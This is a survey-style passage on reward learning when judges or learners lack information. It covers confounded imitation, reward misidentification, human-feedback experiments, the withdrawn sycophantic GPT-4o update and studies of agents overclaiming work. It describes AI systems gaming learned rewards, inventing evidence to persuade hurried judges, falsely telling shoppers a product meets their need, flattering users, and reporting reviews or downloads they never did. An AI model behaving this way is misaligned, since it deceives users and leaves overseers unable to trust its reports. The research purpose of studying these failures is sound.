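The researchers applied the method to DQN, an algorithm that learns Atari games from screen pixels, and covered part of the screen in each of twelve games. In Pong, the demonstrator could see the opponent's paddle but the learner couldn't. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so the records made centre shots look better than they were. The cautious learner hit the ball to the corners instead and won by 21 points, the maximum. Three ordinary versions of DQN lost by more than 20 points.

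The cautious learner averaged 1.04 across the twelve games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. It beat the demonstrator in seven games. The ordinary versions averaged between 0.09 and 0.13, whether they learned from the demonstrator or by playing the masked games themselves.

With a stronger demonstrator, the average fell to 0.55, mainly because the standard was higher. The learner's own scores rose in seven of the games, but in Boxing it lost by about 17 points, although the demonstrator had won by 100. The stronger demonstrator fought in the right half of the ring, which the learner couldn't see. When the researchers covered the left half instead, the learner also reached 100.

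Confounding may not explain all of the large gap between the cautious and ordinary learners. All the learners trained for only one million steps, and the researchers report that the version that played for itself usually began to improve after three million. An ordinary DQN that learns from a demonstrator's choices also gets little chance to correct its estimates for actions the demonstrator avoids, so caution about those actions would help even if nothing were hidden. The paper doesn't compare its method with simply copying the demonstrator, or with existing cautious methods such as CQL. Either comparison would help show how much of the improvement came from handling hidden causes.

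### How the choice of hidden variable affects the result

The researchers decided which variable to hide in each of these simulations, and their choice partly determined the result.

For the Atari tests, Li and colleagues chose to mask things they thought a player could do without. In many of the games, these were only the score and the number of lives left. A good policy for the masked game therefore probably existed, and the experiments tested whether the learner could find it. It is also doubtful that the score display is a confounder, since it would have to affect both the demonstrator's choices and what happens next. The researchers suggest that the score can indicate the difficulty level, but they do not measure how strongly it affected either.

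Juliani and colleagues used a statistical test to find readings that were related to later rewards after controlling for the other readings. In the hopper task, causal shaping tended to help more when this relationship was stronger, until the missing readings were essential and no method learned to hop well. This helps explain the method, but a hospital could not use the test to decide whether the method would help, because the test requires the values of the hidden variable.

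The theorems also assume that the hidden variable takes a fresh value at every step, as in Zhang and Bareinboim's example of the physician. A gust of wind may come close to this, but a thigh angle or the position of an opponent's paddle changes little from one step to the next. The scores for robots and Atari games are therefore evidence of how the methods perform in practice, not tests of the theorems.

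Nearly all the demonstrators were programs. People supplied less than 1% of the records for the two robot-hand tasks and none for the others. The simulations can show that a method works when a particular reading is missing, but not how often human decisions depend on such missing information.

### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

The learners in all these tests had access to the true rewards. When a reward is learned from people's preferences, a hidden or misleading cause can change the goal itself. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made an early systematic study of this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Causal confusion is their term for a reward model relying on something that accompanies good behaviour in the training data but does not make it good.

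The experiments used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. A program compared every possible pair of 324 trajectories of varying quality, 52,326 pairs in all, and always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train a robot.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
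|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models scored these failing robots higher than the successful ones, so the training algorithm had worked and the reward was wrong.

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The true reward penalizes the distance between spoon and mouth, but the model learned to reward movement in one direction. The two rewards agree until the spoon reaches the mouth; beyond it, the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. The test pairs came from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs, so they rarely included this mistake.

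In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high rewards in the training data, so the robot could collect a large learned reward by spinning much faster than any arm in that data.

The researchers then varied the conditions one at a time:

- **Distracting features:** Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input greatly improved reaching. It didn't help feeding, where the model had misused the position of the spoon, which does matter.
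- **Noise:** When the simulated judge made mistakes, behaviour became much worse while accuracy on new pairs stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. In one test, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, and adding more data of the same quality seemed to make the behaviour worse.
- **Amount of data:** Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching.
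- **Hidden causes:** In another version of the feeding task, a reward model with all the relevant information led to 97% success. When the researchers hid the food from it, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

The last result most closely resembles the case where a person knows something that the machine cannot observe. The simulated judge's preferences depended on the food, and the reward model had to explain them using other features, such as the angle of a joint. Even without seeing the food, the robot succeeded at the task 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

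Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the robot for straying from the training data, much as RLHF penalizes a language model for departing from its reference policy. Performance got worse because the robot exploited the penalty as well. They suggest collecting new comparisons as the robot's behaviour changes. A judge could then correct the reward model if they could see that the spoon was behind the patient's head.

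These experiments all used small reward models and a program as the judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later found a similar mismatch in an experiment with chatbot responses, where people had made many of the comparisons.

Juliani and colleagues tested a less risky use of a learned reward. One of their comparison methods, T-REX, learns a reward function from ranked trajectories, and they used this function only as a shaping potential alongside the true reward. The mean score was 4% lower than without shaping. The tasks differ from those of Tien and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a small loss is to be expected when a flawed reward model only guides exploration and the true reward still defines the goal.

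## Experiments with human judges and reports from deployed systems

To find out how beliefs affect real people's feedback, researchers have to change what people believe and see whether their feedback changes. Shaheen and colleagues did this in a 2026 experiment in which 211 people helped a cartoon elf plan routes past holes to a cookie.

### Beliefs about the ground

The experiment used 20 maps, each a 6-by-12 grid with 12 to 25 holes. For each map, the researchers calculated the best routes on stable ground, where the elf never slips, and on slippery ground, where it has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole whenever it is on a square next to one. The rewards were the same in both cases: −1 point for each step, +10 for the cookie, and −100 for falling into a hole. The best routes on stable ground could pass beside the holes, while those on slippery ground made detours to avoid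 them.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant grassy or icy maps. As a baseline, participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes and drew their own route. Each person then read a randomly chosen message to either relax because the ground was stable or be careful because the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants rated the risk again, then compared, corrected and obstructed routes in random order. They corrected a route by dragging points on it and obstructed one by placing up to five obstacles, each of which forced the elf to plan a new route from that point.

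The researchers scored the feedback by how much closer the resulting routes were to the best routes for slippery ground than to those for stable ground. They then used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through a measured intermediate step and the part that does not. Here the intermediate step was the rated risk of slipping. The analysis estimates how much the warning raised this rating, and how much feedback varied with the rating among people who had read the same message. Multiplying these two numbers gives the effect of the warning through beliefs. In standard deviations, the results were:

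| | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the warning on the rated risk | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Change in feedback per unit of rated risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the warning through beliefs (95% interval) | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| Remaining effect of the warning | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Adding the last two rows gives a large total effect of about one standard deviation on both kinds of map. The measured belief accounts for about 56% of this effect on the grassy maps and 33% on the icy ones.

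The total effect is convincing because the researchers assigned the messages at random. They did not assign beliefs at random, so the division of the effect into two parts is less certain. A timid person might rate slipping as more likely and also keep away from edges even on safe ground, which would make beliefs look more important than they are. The baseline measurements help correct for this. Beliefs could also look less important than they are, because one question with five possible answers measures a belief only roughly, and part of the remaining effect may come from beliefs it missed. Some participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people which routes to choose, although the warning began with "BE CAREFUL!"

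The effects did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback. They could still differ somewhat, but developers probably can't avoid the problem just by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

About 81% of the participants were undergraduates, their average age was 20, and nearly all were affiliated with Arizona State University. The effect probably exists in other groups too, since there is no obvious reason why only students would let a belief about slipping affect their choice of route. Its size is harder to generalise because professional raters work from detailed guidelines and judge many similar cases, which might correct their mistaken beliefs or give all of them the same one. Most mistaken beliefs are also less extreme than the ones these messages produced.

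The researchers did not train an agent on the feedback, so it is unclear how much harm the mistaken beliefs would do. Under the slippery assumption, a step beside a hole loses about 33 points on average from falling alone, and a learner could mistake this expected loss for a strong dislike of edges. The mistake would matter little if every map had a short detour, but if the only route ran past a hole, an agent might not fetch the cookie. Methods that infer mistaken beliefs together with rewards might prevent this, but nobody has tried them on these participants' feedback.

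People might have changed their minds if they had watched the elf walk safely past a hole, but the experiment did not allow this. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that seeing this would always be enough, since a cautious person may never let the agent take the step that would prove them wrong.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

People can understand the environment perfectly and still misjudge how well the agent will perform. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better if the car will drive perfectly after training, but not if it will sometimes swerve. A judge who watches one successful trip along the cliff must therefore guess how well the car will drive in future.

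Their preference model has the same logistic form as the Bradley–Terry model, but replaces each clip's return with the sum of its actions' advantages. The judge calculates these advantages for the policy they imagine the agent will follow, so the turn towards the cliff has a high advantage if they expect perfect driving and a low one if they expect swerving.

A judge should not always assume the agent will behave optimally. Dandekar and colleagues tested this idea in a small grid with cliffs, where a simulated judge gave feedback to an agent that made some of its moves at random. When the agent made no random moves, it earned an average return of 7.9 with a judge who knew this and 3.5 with a judge who thought half the moves would be random. When half the moves really were random, it earned −7.4 with the judge who knew this and −8.5 with the judge who expected perfect control. With 10% random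 moves, however, the agent did better with the judge who wrongly expected perfect control than with the judge whose belief was correct, by 3.1 to 1.5.

The researchers then tested whether such beliefs affect real people. They showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of videos in which the car drove legally, faster in one video and more cautiously in the other. The final analysis included 46 people in each group.

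Participants who had seen a video of a crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen a video of good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A random participant from the crash group would be more cautious than a random participant from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, so the experiment can't show which video changed people's preferences.

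The way the researchers selected the data weakens this result. They excluded 113 of the 259 participants in quality checks, then used only the answers that people said they were extremely confident about. The videos may have affected people's confidence as well as their preferences. If so, the groups were no longer strictly comparable, even though they were randomly assigned. Seeing a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. To check this, the researchers asked participants what the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated the answers of those who had seen the crash as showing more concern about safety. But people who have just watched a car crash are likely to mention it whether or not it changes what they expect the car to do next.

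People with a low opinion of the car's driving may be right, unlike the false warning about slippery ground. If they are right, training on their cautious preferences could produce a better policy than training on the preferences of someone who expected perfect driving.

### Judges with little time

In both experiments, the researchers changed people's beliefs directly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can have a similar effect by making a model's mistakes more convincing. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it used small models from 2023 and later work has disputed part of it.

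The experiment had two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers collected human judgements of the models' outputs before and after RLHF, on 250 questions for each task. The 35 judges of the reading task were native English speakers with experience of similar work, and they had three minutes per question. The 10 judges of the programming task were students who knew Python. They had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Judges earned more money for correct judgements and did not know which model they were judging.

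The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, the reward was a program's success on the two easiest of the benchmark's tests. The researchers chose this rule because their judges usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The rule's results correlated with the judges' assessments almost as strongly (0.59) as the judges' assessments correlated with each other (0.63).

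RLHF made people approve the outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, calculated for questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
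| False positives after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judging errors before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judging errors after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

These rises are 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, though the paper's summary gives them as percentages. The false-positive rates rose by 59% and 62% relative to their starting values. With the specialised reward, judges of the reading task were wrong more than half the time.

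After RLHF, mistakes were harder to find, even though judges spent at least as long checking. The reading judges used their full three minutes for both models, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. In the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the earlier model's was sometimes nonsensical, while the trained model's looked authoritative. In the programming task, the trained model wrote more tangled code, so judges relied on their own simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

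These judges could see the whole passage but had limited time to read it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. With more time, the judges could have found most of the invented quotations. More time would not help in the installation example of Lang and colleagues, because the assistant has deleted the error message and the judge would need a complete log to see it. The two problems can still have the same result if a hurried judge reads only the part of the passage that an argument quotes. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so they did not measure how much of the problem more time would solve.

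### Information missing during training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that in the reading task, the reward models did not receive the story during training, although the human judges had it. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

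The model in training also lacked most of the story, because the code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer to 86–88% of the questions. On those questions the model had to guess, and it could earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. When they reran the original code, it had fallen as the reward rose. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly because text was missing, but the choice of model or prompt also affected how badly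 training went.

This is strong evidence that the reading result is not typical of RLHF, since developers would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about. The original paper's first author defended the reward model's limited view by pointing out that the human judges in an earlier study, which supplied some of the training data, did not see the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids and that the 2024 paper did not mention the restriction.

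The criticism leaves some of the findings intact. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, so the original measurements still show that judges accepted more wrong answers from those particular models. They also did not rerun the programming task. They found that about a third of its prompts had been cut and that a limit on program length might have encouraged dense code, but the task's reward was a plausible imitation of a judge who runs only a few easy tests.

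Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actually being correct. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Both results suggest that a model learns to persuade when its reward doesn't reflect whether it is right. But neither closely matches the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which the agent has information that the judge lacks. In the reading task, the model usually didn't have the correct answer, so it couldn't have been hiding it from the judge.

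### Ratings before and after the outcome

The experiments in *RLHS* come closer to that situation. A shopping chatbot has a table of three products, with a price and eight features for each. The customer can't see the features and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. In one example, options A and C both have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but the table doesn't give its resolution.

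The researchers measured the customer's true utility from the purchase. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that does not meet the requirement scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so option C would score 1 and option A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation told the customer that option B also had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

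To train the chatbots, the researchers had a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, play the customer and compare the service at two shops. With ordinary feedback, it made the comparison as soon as the conversation ended. With hindsight feedback, it first chose a product and received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. For the smaller model Llama 2 7B, the results were as follows, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1:

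| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product that did not meet their requirement, because only that outcome scores below zero. This looks like what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, since the chatbot earned better ratings while customers increasingly overestimated what they were getting.

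The simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate. When the researchers used the chatbot's own small model to simulate them, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12. They argue that this works because the chatbot gains nothing from a false claim if the outcome does not depend on what it said. It can persuade a customer that a television has 8K resolution, but the customer will then receive a prediction based on the product table.

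Two hundred people then tested chatbots based on a slightly newer model, Llama 3 8B. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Each person had one shopping task and could ask about the required feature and the price. They rated the service from 1 to 5 twice, before and after learning whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

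| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so a developer who looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to reject the worse one. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction also had no significant correlation with true utility. This is good evidence that such a chatbot can mislead real customers, at least when they are not spending their own money and have no other way to check facts such as a television's resolution.

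The study is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because a language model provided all the feedback used for training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward from such a judge inherits the judge's blind spots. The judge in the shopping experiments was tested on ten scenarios, each with 30 participants, and agreed with the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority in only 90% of scenarios would still match it in all ten about a third of the time. Comparing the judge only with the majority also leaves out how many participants disagreed.

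In the shopping task, errors from mispredicting the future are hard to separate from errors from seeing too little. The television's resolution was already fixed when the customer gave the first rating, but the customer couldn't see it. Showing the judge the product table during the conversation might have worked as well as revealing the outcome later, but the researchers did not test this. Because they changed what the judge knew while keeping the products, chatbots and training methods the same, their results are the most direct evidence among the experiments described here that training a language model with a better-informed judge makes it more honest.

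The false claims may also spread beyond shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented statements, the question-answering score fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback from the shopping task, and rose to 58% after training with hindsight. These changes are modest, but the training data covered only shopping.

### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

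Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reported that such ratings can favour agreeable responses. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this tendency. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that reproduces part of the company's first statement, quotes a similar explanation, that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

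OpenAI's tests before release had also depended partly on users' approval. A small group of users tried the update, and the results suggested that they liked it. The results of automated tests were also positive, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

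This account is credible on what happened, because OpenAI was admitting a mistake, but it is much less informative about the cause. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using the model's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The account does not describe a test in which OpenAI retrained the model without the ratings and left everything else the same.

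Even if the ratings were the main cause of the flattery, the reason may not have been that the raters and the chatbot observed different things. A person who receives flattery can read every word of it. They may recognise it as flattery and enjoy it, they may believe it because they can't check whether their business plan is as good as the chatbot says, or they may fail to foresee that acting on an angry impulse will hurt them. Only the second case clearly involves missing information about the present. To separate these explanations, developers could have two groups of raters judge the same responses, give only one group an expert's assessment or a report of what happened later, and train a model on each group's ratings. If both models flattered people equally, the missing information would not be the main problem.

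### Agents that report work they did not do

When an AI agent works alone for an hour, its user often reads only the final report. The agent's transcript records every file it opened and every command it ran, but may be far too long to read. This resembles the installation example, except that the evidence usually still exists.

AI developers have found that their own models sometimes make false reports. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a published document on the model's abilities and risks, describes a case in which the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, covers failures in the company's everyday use of the model. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, says the card draws on 886 internal sessions. The listed failures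 include skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

Independent researchers have tried to measure how common this is. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared their final reports with their transcripts. A report counted as overclaiming, whatever the agent's intentions, if it described work that the transcript showed the agent had not done, such as reading a file it never opened.

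The agents failed to read all the files in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these runs (about 55% of all runs), the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. The false claims also hid real failures, since agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

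The rate in ordinary use appears to be much lower, at least for serious cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that another AI system had reviewed and approved their work. The two figures measure different things, because Tosato's includes any undisclosed gap in a task that asked for every file, while Transluce counted only severe cases across whatever tasks people were doing.

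The closest match to the hidden CUDA failure comes from tests that gave agents tasks they could not complete. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports that agents often guessed, simulated a result or silently switched to another source of information, then answered confidently. Several models created a file and presented it as one they had downloaded. The users' instructions had not encouraged any of this.

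These findings show that users who rely on final reports are often misinformed, but not that the agents learned to misreport from judges who saw too little. Training on people's approval of final reports could produce this behaviour, but so could an automatic check that rewards results that look finished. An agent might also imitate the many human reports in its training data that end by saying the work is complete. Or it might lose track of which files it has read during a long task, in which case its report would be false even though nothing in training had rewarded false reports.

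The laboratory cases describe only finished models, so separating these causes would require training two copies of an agent on the same tasks with the same amount of feedback. One copy's graders would see only its final reports, while the other's would also see a reliable summary of the transcript. If unequal observation were the main cause, the second copy should make far fewer false claims, including on new tasks where nobody checks the transcript.

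## The cost of human feedback, and how to spend a limited budget

Graders who read a summary of an agent's transcript take longer than graders who read only its final report. A developer with a fixed budget therefore gets fewer judgements from them.

### What a judgement costs

The price of a judgement depends mostly on how long it takes and how few people can make it. In the hate speech study *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for $416, or about 8 cents each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the making of a reward model, reports that comparing two responses cost 10 to 70 cents and took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked for about nine months. Experts cost far more. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a company paid at least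 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist questions, such as which laboratory methods would suit a study of gene regulation. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost about $200.

Language models are usually cheaper than human annotators. In the hate speech study, GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. But the price depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates a quarter of a cent per example for a model that researchers run themselves and 36 cents for GPT-5.2 Pro. Having three crowdworkers label an example cost £0.41, so GPT-5.2 Pro saved little.

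These prices do not include the cost of finding out what a judge could not see. In the 2024 experiment on misleading arguments, judges had three minutes for passages that take about 15 minutes to read. At the same hourly wage, a judgement from someone who had read the whole passage would cost about five times as much.

Early work on preference learning, including that of Christiano and colleagues, tried to ask people as few questions as possible. Their backflip took about 900 judgements. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) says their method needs feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes it for needing at least 5,500 human inputs, but the backflip shows that some tasks need fewer. At 10 to 70 cents each, 5,500 comparisons would cost between $550 and $3,850.

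### Choosing which questions to ask

In active preference learning, the program chooses which comparison to ask about next. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on the same answers and asked about the clips where the models' predictions varied most.

A question is useful if its answer would help distinguish between explanations that are still plausible. Suppose a robot carrying coffee assigns equal probability to two explanations, that its user wants the cup kept away from people and that the user doesn't care. If the user would choose the wider path 90% of the time under the first explanation and 10% under the second, a single answer makes one explanation 90% likely. If the user would choose it 90% of the time under both, the answer doesn't change either probability.

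Many algorithms pick the question with the highest mutual information:

I(w; q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q)]

Here w stands for the unknown weights in the person's reward function, q for the answer, and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the coffee example, the first question reduces the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so it provides about 0.53 bits of information.

Liu and colleagues describe a related measure for reward models that add up weighted features. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person prefers the first option, and to the square of the difference in features. For the same difference, a comparison with even odds provides about five times as much information as one that the person would decide the same way 95% of the time. Some methods also choose whom to ask, since a judge's reliability may vary by topic.

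Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, deal with people who teach some parts of a task better than others. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. The robot then starts with a wrong estimate of how much people matter, and ordinary active learning spends its first questions undoing the error. Their algorithm works as follows:

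1. The robot estimates the weights of features such as distance to the laptop from a few demonstrations.
2. It sorts the features into those that the person taught well, those that the person taught poorly, and those irrelevant to the task. A language model helps to identify the irrelevant ones.
3. It keeps its estimates for the first group, discards them for the second, and assumes that the weights in the third are close to zero.
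4. It asks the comparison with the highest mutual information, updates its estimates, and repeats this step.

Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the poorly taught features, so the robot mostly asks about those. In simulations of two tasks, the researchers scored each method by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest. The new method scored 13.0% higher than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after four questions in one version of a task with a stove. The new method also worked better than the standard one in a test with 12 human participants, though the researchers told the program which feature was poorly taught.

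A program may not need to know the whole reward function to choose a good policy. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks about pairs of trajectories for which several estimates of the difference in long-term value disagree most. With ten questions per task, this method averaged about 83 points on seven simulated robot-arm tasks. With the rest of the training unchanged, choosing questions at random averaged 58, and choosing those on which the reward models disagreed averaged 57. Choosing questions by reward-model disagreement can evidently lead a program to ask about behaviour that no good policy would produce.

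All these methods treat the person's answers as informative about the true reward, apart from some random error. When the reward estimate for a hidden failure is uncertain, they may well select a question about one, but a person who cannot see the failure will give the wrong answer. Choosing questions efficiently would then only make the estimate converge on the wrong reward sooner.

### Paying to see the reward

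In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study agents that choose an action at each step and decide whether to see the resulting reward, at a fixed cost c. The agent receives the reward either way, so seeing it is useful only if that improves later choices.

Suppose a delivery robot knows that its usual route is worth 5 points per trip. A new route is worth either 0 or 8 points per trip, with equal probability, and only the user can tell which. Without asking, the robot should keep to the usual route, because the new one is worth 4 points on average. If it tries the new route once and asks, it loses 1 point on average on that trip, but it can then take the better route on later trips, which is worth 6.5 points on average. With ten trips left, including the trial, the average gain is 9 × 1.5 − 1 = 12.5 points, so asking is worthwhile if the burden on the user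 is less than 12.5 points. With two trips left, the burden must be less than half a point.

Krueger and colleagues conclude that in bandit problems, where actions do not affect later states, the best strategy is to observe rewards for a while and then stop for good. This is because an agent that skips an observation learns nothing new and has less time left at the next step to use any information.

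Deciding when to stop asking for ratings is hard. If ratings are noisy, a single one rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that values each rating separately will stop too early. The researchers propose estimating how many ratings it would take to change which option looks best. The agent asks for more only if their total cost is less than some multiple of what it expects to lose by settling for the current best option. In their simulations, this rule never quite beat the best alternative at any given cost per rating, but it was more reliable across different costs.

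An agent that is penalized for each reward it observes also loses more when telling nearly equal options apart. In an ordinary bandit problem, trying the slightly worse option loses very little, but here the agent incurs the full penalty every time it observes a reward. In the worst case, its total loss over n steps grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2).

When actions affect later states, some rewards are never worth asking for. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so learning the reward for that position cannot help a program choose a move. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, relate this problem to a kind of Markov decision process in which the state includes what the agent knows. The agent can then plan its questions several steps ahead.

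Krueger and colleagues let the agent ask only about what is happening now. They point out that this restriction is natural when the person can observe something that the agent cannot. A user who sees a robot driving fast on a wet floor can take the water into account in the rating. If the robot later asked about driving fast in that hallway, its description would leave out the water. But somebody has to be available whenever the robot might ask, which is itself expensive.

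### Rewards that the agent may never see

Sometimes an agent cannot get a rating because the supervisor has gone home or a sensor has failed. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees each reward. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, so the agent can plan how to learn more about the rewards. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), pressing a button turns monitoring on, and the agent loses points while monitoring is on. Once the agent knows where the goal is, it should go there with monitoring off, because it still earns the reward without seeing it.

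An agent that can never see certain rewards may be unable to find out which policy is best. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the example of three paths. The right path leads to a snake, and the middle path leads to gold. The left path leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent would never see which. Their agent assumes the worst about rewards that remain invisible, so it takes the gold.

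The researchers' algorithm spends some of its time trying to observe every reward it has not yet seen, because an agent that assumed the worst from the start would never try anything unfamiliar. The rest of the time, it treats unseen rewards as the lowest possible, because an agent that stayed optimistic would keep returning to the left path forever. The researchers prove a limit on how much experience the algorithm needs, and it learned faster than an earlier method in more than four dozen tests.

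Some invisible rewards don't affect which policy is optimal. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem solvable if some policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent cannot rule out. An invisible reward at the starting position, which every policy visits once, would not make a problem unsolvable.

The theory assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. Human judges often do neither. In the CUDA example, the user rates a log that leaves out the failure, and the agent can't tell that the rating is unreliable. Letting users answer "I can't tell" would bring the problem closer to the theory. If the agent then assumed the worst about every log without a CUDA entry, it would have no reason to hide errors. But it would also attempt installations that usually fail, because stopping after the drivers also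 leaves no CUDA entry in the log. A very suspicious judge causes the agent to make the same wasteful attempts.

### Consulting the person part of the time

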